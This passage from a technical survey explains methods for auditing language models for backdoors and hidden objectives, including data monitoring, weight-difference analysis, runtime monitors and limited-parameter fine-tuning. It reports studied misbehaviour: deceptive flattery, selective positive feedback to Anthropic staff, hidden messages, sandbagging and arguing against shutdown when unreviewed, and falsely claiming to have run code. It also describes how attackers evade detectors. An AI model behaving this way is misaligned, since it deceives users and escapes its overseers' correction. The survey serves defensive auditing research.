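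### Monitoring the training data

Examining the training data worked better. For the three further models, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 per cent of the training examples were poisoned, meaning that they taught the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random transcripts from each training set and had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning they were from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the data | Transcripts rated 5 | Of these, actually poisoned |
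|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The counts are too small for precise rates, but even one correct alarm can start an investigation. The method works because the behaviour is common in this data. When 3.125 per cent of the transcripts are poisoned, a sample of 100 has a 96 per cent chance of containing at least one. The training set is an input distribution that gives the trigger a large mass, and the auditor can sample from it without guessing the trigger.

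This advantage shrinks when poisoned examples are a tiny part of a large dataset. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters during pretraining. In a dataset of 100 million documents, that would be one in 400,000. A monitor would have to read about 1.2 million documents for a 95 per cent chance of encountering a poisoned one, and would then have to recognise it. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker may be able to write poisoned data that looks harmless. Outside auditors often have no access to the training data.

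### Broad and narrow objectives

A hidden objective that affects many answers has a large trigger mass, so the energy bound allows it to be prominent in the coefficients. The behaviours in AuditBench cover much of the range from broad to narrow, and the table lists six of them in roughly that order. The last column is a judgement based on Sheshadri and colleagues' descriptions, not a measured frequency.

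| Behaviour | When the model shows it | Where it would be common |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Always | Almost any set of prompts |
| Emotional bonding | In conversations it can steer towards attachment | Personal conversations |
| Excessive deference | When the user is wrong | Prompts that contain mistakes |
| Scepticism about AI regulation | When discussing specific legislation | Policy questions |
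| Only positive feedback | When the user is an Anthropic researcher | Conversations within Anthropic |
| Hidden messages about AI welfare | When it believes it is generating synthetic data | Systems that produce training data |

Suppose a grader gives a reply 1 if it is flattering and 0 if it is not. The original model scores 0.1 on average and the altered model scores 0.6, so the constant coefficient has risen by 0.5. A sample of 1,000 prompts estimates this coefficient with a standard error of about 0.016, so a spectral audit would easily detect the change. Now suppose the same change occurs only in chats about AI legislation, which make up one chat in 1,000. The constant coefficient rises by only 0.0005, and the same sample would not reveal it.

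Even to detect flattery, the auditor has to choose a suitable output to score and know what score to expect from an honest model. The auditor also can't tell from a high average score why the model flatters people.

An objective can be broad even if each of its effects depends on the subject. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published an experiment in which teams investigated a model that they knew might have a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. Such an objective can influence answers on many subjects, so its total trigger mass may be large even when each exploit is rare. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams discovered it. Lamerton and Roger report that sparse autoencoders could help recover the objective, but that direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions.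 The experiment suggests that a broad objective leaves evidence that investigators can find, but it did not test whether the objective was visible in spectral coefficients.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the AuditBench models with an AI investigator, which questions a model and submits ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Using only ordinary chat, the investigator guessed correctly in 35.5 per cent of runs. It reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, because these appear in ordinary replies. It rarely discovered that a model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

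A different way of sampling made that behaviour easy to find. When the investigator had the model write the user's messages, the model often produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, as users in its training data had. The investigator followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. This is a change of measure in which the suspect model supplies D′, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger.

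Detection depends on how a behaviour was trained into the model as well as on its trigger mass. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted the same 14 behaviours in different ways and also varied how they trained the models to conceal them. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Groups trained on documents that described the behaviour were easier than those trained on example conversations.

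### Audit data and deployment data

A behaviour can be rare during an audit and common after release, as with the hypothetical bank's loan classifier. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* gives a clear example in five pairs of models built from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaves when its system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede a conversation) states that nobody reviews its replies. Depending on the pair, it may ignore obvious dangers, endorse faulty reasoning, leave tasks unfinished, recommend harmful quick fixes or argue against being shut down. The other model behaves well in all conditions.

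The researchers tried ten attacks to make the models reveal these behaviours and generated 100 replies from each model for each attack. The models with a hidden behaviour showed it about as often as their controls, so the attacks did not distinguish the two.

Suppose one audit prompt in 10,000 mentions a lack of review, but half of the prompts after release do. The limit on the energy of h is then 5,000 times larger after release than in the audit.

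In this case, an auditor who suspects the condition can add it to the test prompts. Other signs of deployment are harder to reproduce. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* mentions earlier research on backdoors that respond to events after the model's training cutoff. Test prompts written before such events can't refer to them, but users will routinely mention them a few months later. An auditor can invent future events, but the model may not react to invented news as it would to real news.

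The secret loyalty differs from these examples because its condition is probably rare both in audits and among the general public. Its harm comes from a small number of users with extreme views, so measuring the model's behaviour on deployment data might not reveal the loyalty.

### Traces on ordinary text

A backdoor may also change a model slightly on inputs outside T, which would give an auditor something to find without the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tested how much different methods depend on such traces, using five backdoors implanted in Qwen3.5-4B. With one of them, the model mentioned whales in 94 per cent of its replies to prompts containing a particular string and in none of its replies to other prompts.

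Still, the backdoor raised the probability of whale-related words on ordinary text. Using only 1,000 ordinary texts, the output comparison from *Diff Mining* ranked one of these words first among 72,558 candidates. The researchers then trained another version of the backdoor to avoid giving these words probability on prompts without the trigger. In the same comparison, the highest-ranked whale-related word came 8,582nd.

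The table shows the best rank of a whale-related word under three methods. The first compares the models' weights, the second their activations on ordinary text, and the third their outputs on ordinary text.

| What the method compares | Original backdoor | Trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts | Internal units reordered and rescaled | Only input-reading weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
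| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

The weight comparison still found the backdoor after training had removed the trace, because it doesn't depend on the altered model's response to any text. It finds the main directions in which training changed each layer's output and translates them into words. Reordering a layer's internal units hides this change, because the layer computes the same function but the entries of its weight matrices no longer line up with those of the base model. The comparison also fails if training changes only the weights applied to a layer's input, because it uses the weights that produce the layer's output.

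In 11 of 12 tests across all five backdoors, the weight comparison ranked a relevant word among the top ten. The researchers knew which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to notice them in the list. In one case, a harmless control model gave the same result as the backdoored one, so the method had detected the topic of the fine-tuning, not the backdoor.

A rare trigger can have a strong effect on the weights because the auditor's input distribution plays no part in training. For a single weight matrix and the simplest training method, the total change is

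ΔW = Σ gₜ·xₜᵀ,

where the sum runs over all token positions t in the training data. Here xₜ is the activation that enters the matrix, and gₜ is the correction that training makes to its output there. The trigger's effect on ΔW depends on how often it occurs in the training data and how large the corrections are, so its probability in later use does not matter.

The backdoor's frequency in the training data therefore still matters. In these experiments, 20 to 50 per cent of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* warns that with a much smaller share, which the experiments did not test, legitimate changes could dominate the main directions of ΔW and hide the backdoor.

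### Monitoring weight-difference directions

Zhong and Raghunathan use the weight difference to monitor a model while people use it. They select two matrices in each layer and take the 20 directions in which each matrix's output changed most. For every token, they measure how closely its activation aligns with each direction. The monitor records the lowest and highest alignment so far and flags any input whose alignment falls outside this range.

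Recording extremes avoids the dilution that affects an average. A triggered input can set a new record even after a million ordinary inputs. False alarms also become less common as the number of inputs grows. If the inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, the nth input sets a new minimum or maximum in a given direction with probability at most 2/n. For t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1 per cent after 256,000 inputs.

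Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type. In seven of them, the monitor flagged more than 99 per cent of triggered conversations by the end of the model's reply. It flagged 93 per cent in another and 67 per cent in the last. Their text gives a range of 93 to 100 per cent, which leaves out the 67 per cent result. The false-alarm rate on normal traffic stayed below 1 per cent.

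The monitor did worst on a trigger that included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occurred in the traffic used to set the normal range. It did much better with less common trigger words. This method detects rare triggers more easily than common ones because normal traffic has not already widened the range to include them.

The monitor needs the weights of the base and fine-tuned models, and the activations during use. It can stop a triggered conversation, but it has nothing to flag until someone uses the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried using the directions for auditing, by searching a large set of chats for those that aligned most strongly with each direction. The method avoids averaging, but they state that this search cannot reveal a backdoor if none of the chats contains its trigger.

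### Reading a trigger from the weights

It may be possible to recover a trigger without having any input that contains it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) studies small models that answer questions about capital cities. A backdoor makes them agree with a user's wrong suggestion when the question begins with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Khilar's method looks for tokens to which the fine-tuned layers have become unusually sensitive, without running the suspect model.

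For each token, the method takes its typical activation x in the trusted base model and computes ‖ΔW·x‖, which measures how much the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. These values mostly reflect the base model. The values for two unrelated harmless fine-tunes correlated at 0.78 across the vocabulary. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations each value lies above its average for harmless fine-tunes. The method scans every other layer from 0 to 8 and returns the word-like token with the highest score in any of them.

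For all 14 ordinary backdoors in Khilar's main test, this token belonged to the trigger phrase. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The method scores every token the same way, however often it appears in text.

The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, the base model and at least six harmless fine-tunes of that base, which can be for different tasks. Most downloaded models don't come with these fine-tunes, so the auditor may have to train them. The method produces a single token, and the auditor must still work out the full phrase and check that it activates a backdoor.

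Attackers who know the method can evade it. Khilar tested an attack that kept the backdoor out of the first 13 layers and filled those layers with harmless-looking changes. The method then recovered none of 16 triggers, although some versions of the attack also damaged the backdoor. A more effective attack used a training penalty to keep the trigger's score low. The method failed for both triggers at every penalty strength, while the backdoor kept working and ordinary accuracy did not suffer. In each of these models, the trigger still had the highest score at some individual site, but not overall.

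The undetectability theorems do not contradict Khilar's positive results, because the theorems assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, while Khilar's attackers had to teach the backdoor through training. In Khilar's experiments, the trigger appeared in 12.5 per cent of the training prompts, all the models performed one artificial task, and none had more than about half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance. Results on small models may therefore not carry over to large ones.

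### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

An auditor can also change the suspect model until a hidden behaviour appears on ordinary prompts. In limited-parameter fine-tuning, the auditor briefly trains the model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour but updates only a small random fraction of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour under some hidden condition should extend it to other inputs more easily than one that has to learn it from scratch. This method enlarges T until it includes ordinary inputs, instead of moving the input distribution towards T as a change of measure does.

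*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* first applied the method to the five pairs of models that earlier attacks could not tell apart. Each model was trained for 100 steps on 450 examples, none of which mentioned a lack of review. In every pair, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control when 5 per cent of the parameters were trainable. For most behaviours, the difference was largest when 3 to 10 per cent of the parameters were trainable.

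The method also separated the seven AuditBench models that had passed the preliminary check from the original Qwen3-14B. Here the training examples were related to the hidden behaviours but did not match them. For example, those for the model sceptical of AI legislation contained dismissals of internal safety checks and calls for the rapid release of advanced AI.

A further test used a behaviour that nobody had implanted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely reports that it has run code, but only a large automated search had found prompts that cause this. Fine-tuning just 5 per cent of the parameters on examples of this behaviour brought it to 64 per cent of the level reached by fine-tuning all of them. The same procedure had no effect on angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs, which the search had not found in this model.

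The auditor needs permission to fine-tune the model, examples of each suspected behaviour, and a control model or several control behaviours. The fraction of trainable parameters must be large enough for some models to learn the behaviour, but small enough that not all of them do. The researchers have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm, and they have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. A positive result would suggest that the model shows the behaviour on some inputs, but it would not identify those inputs or show how common they are in use.
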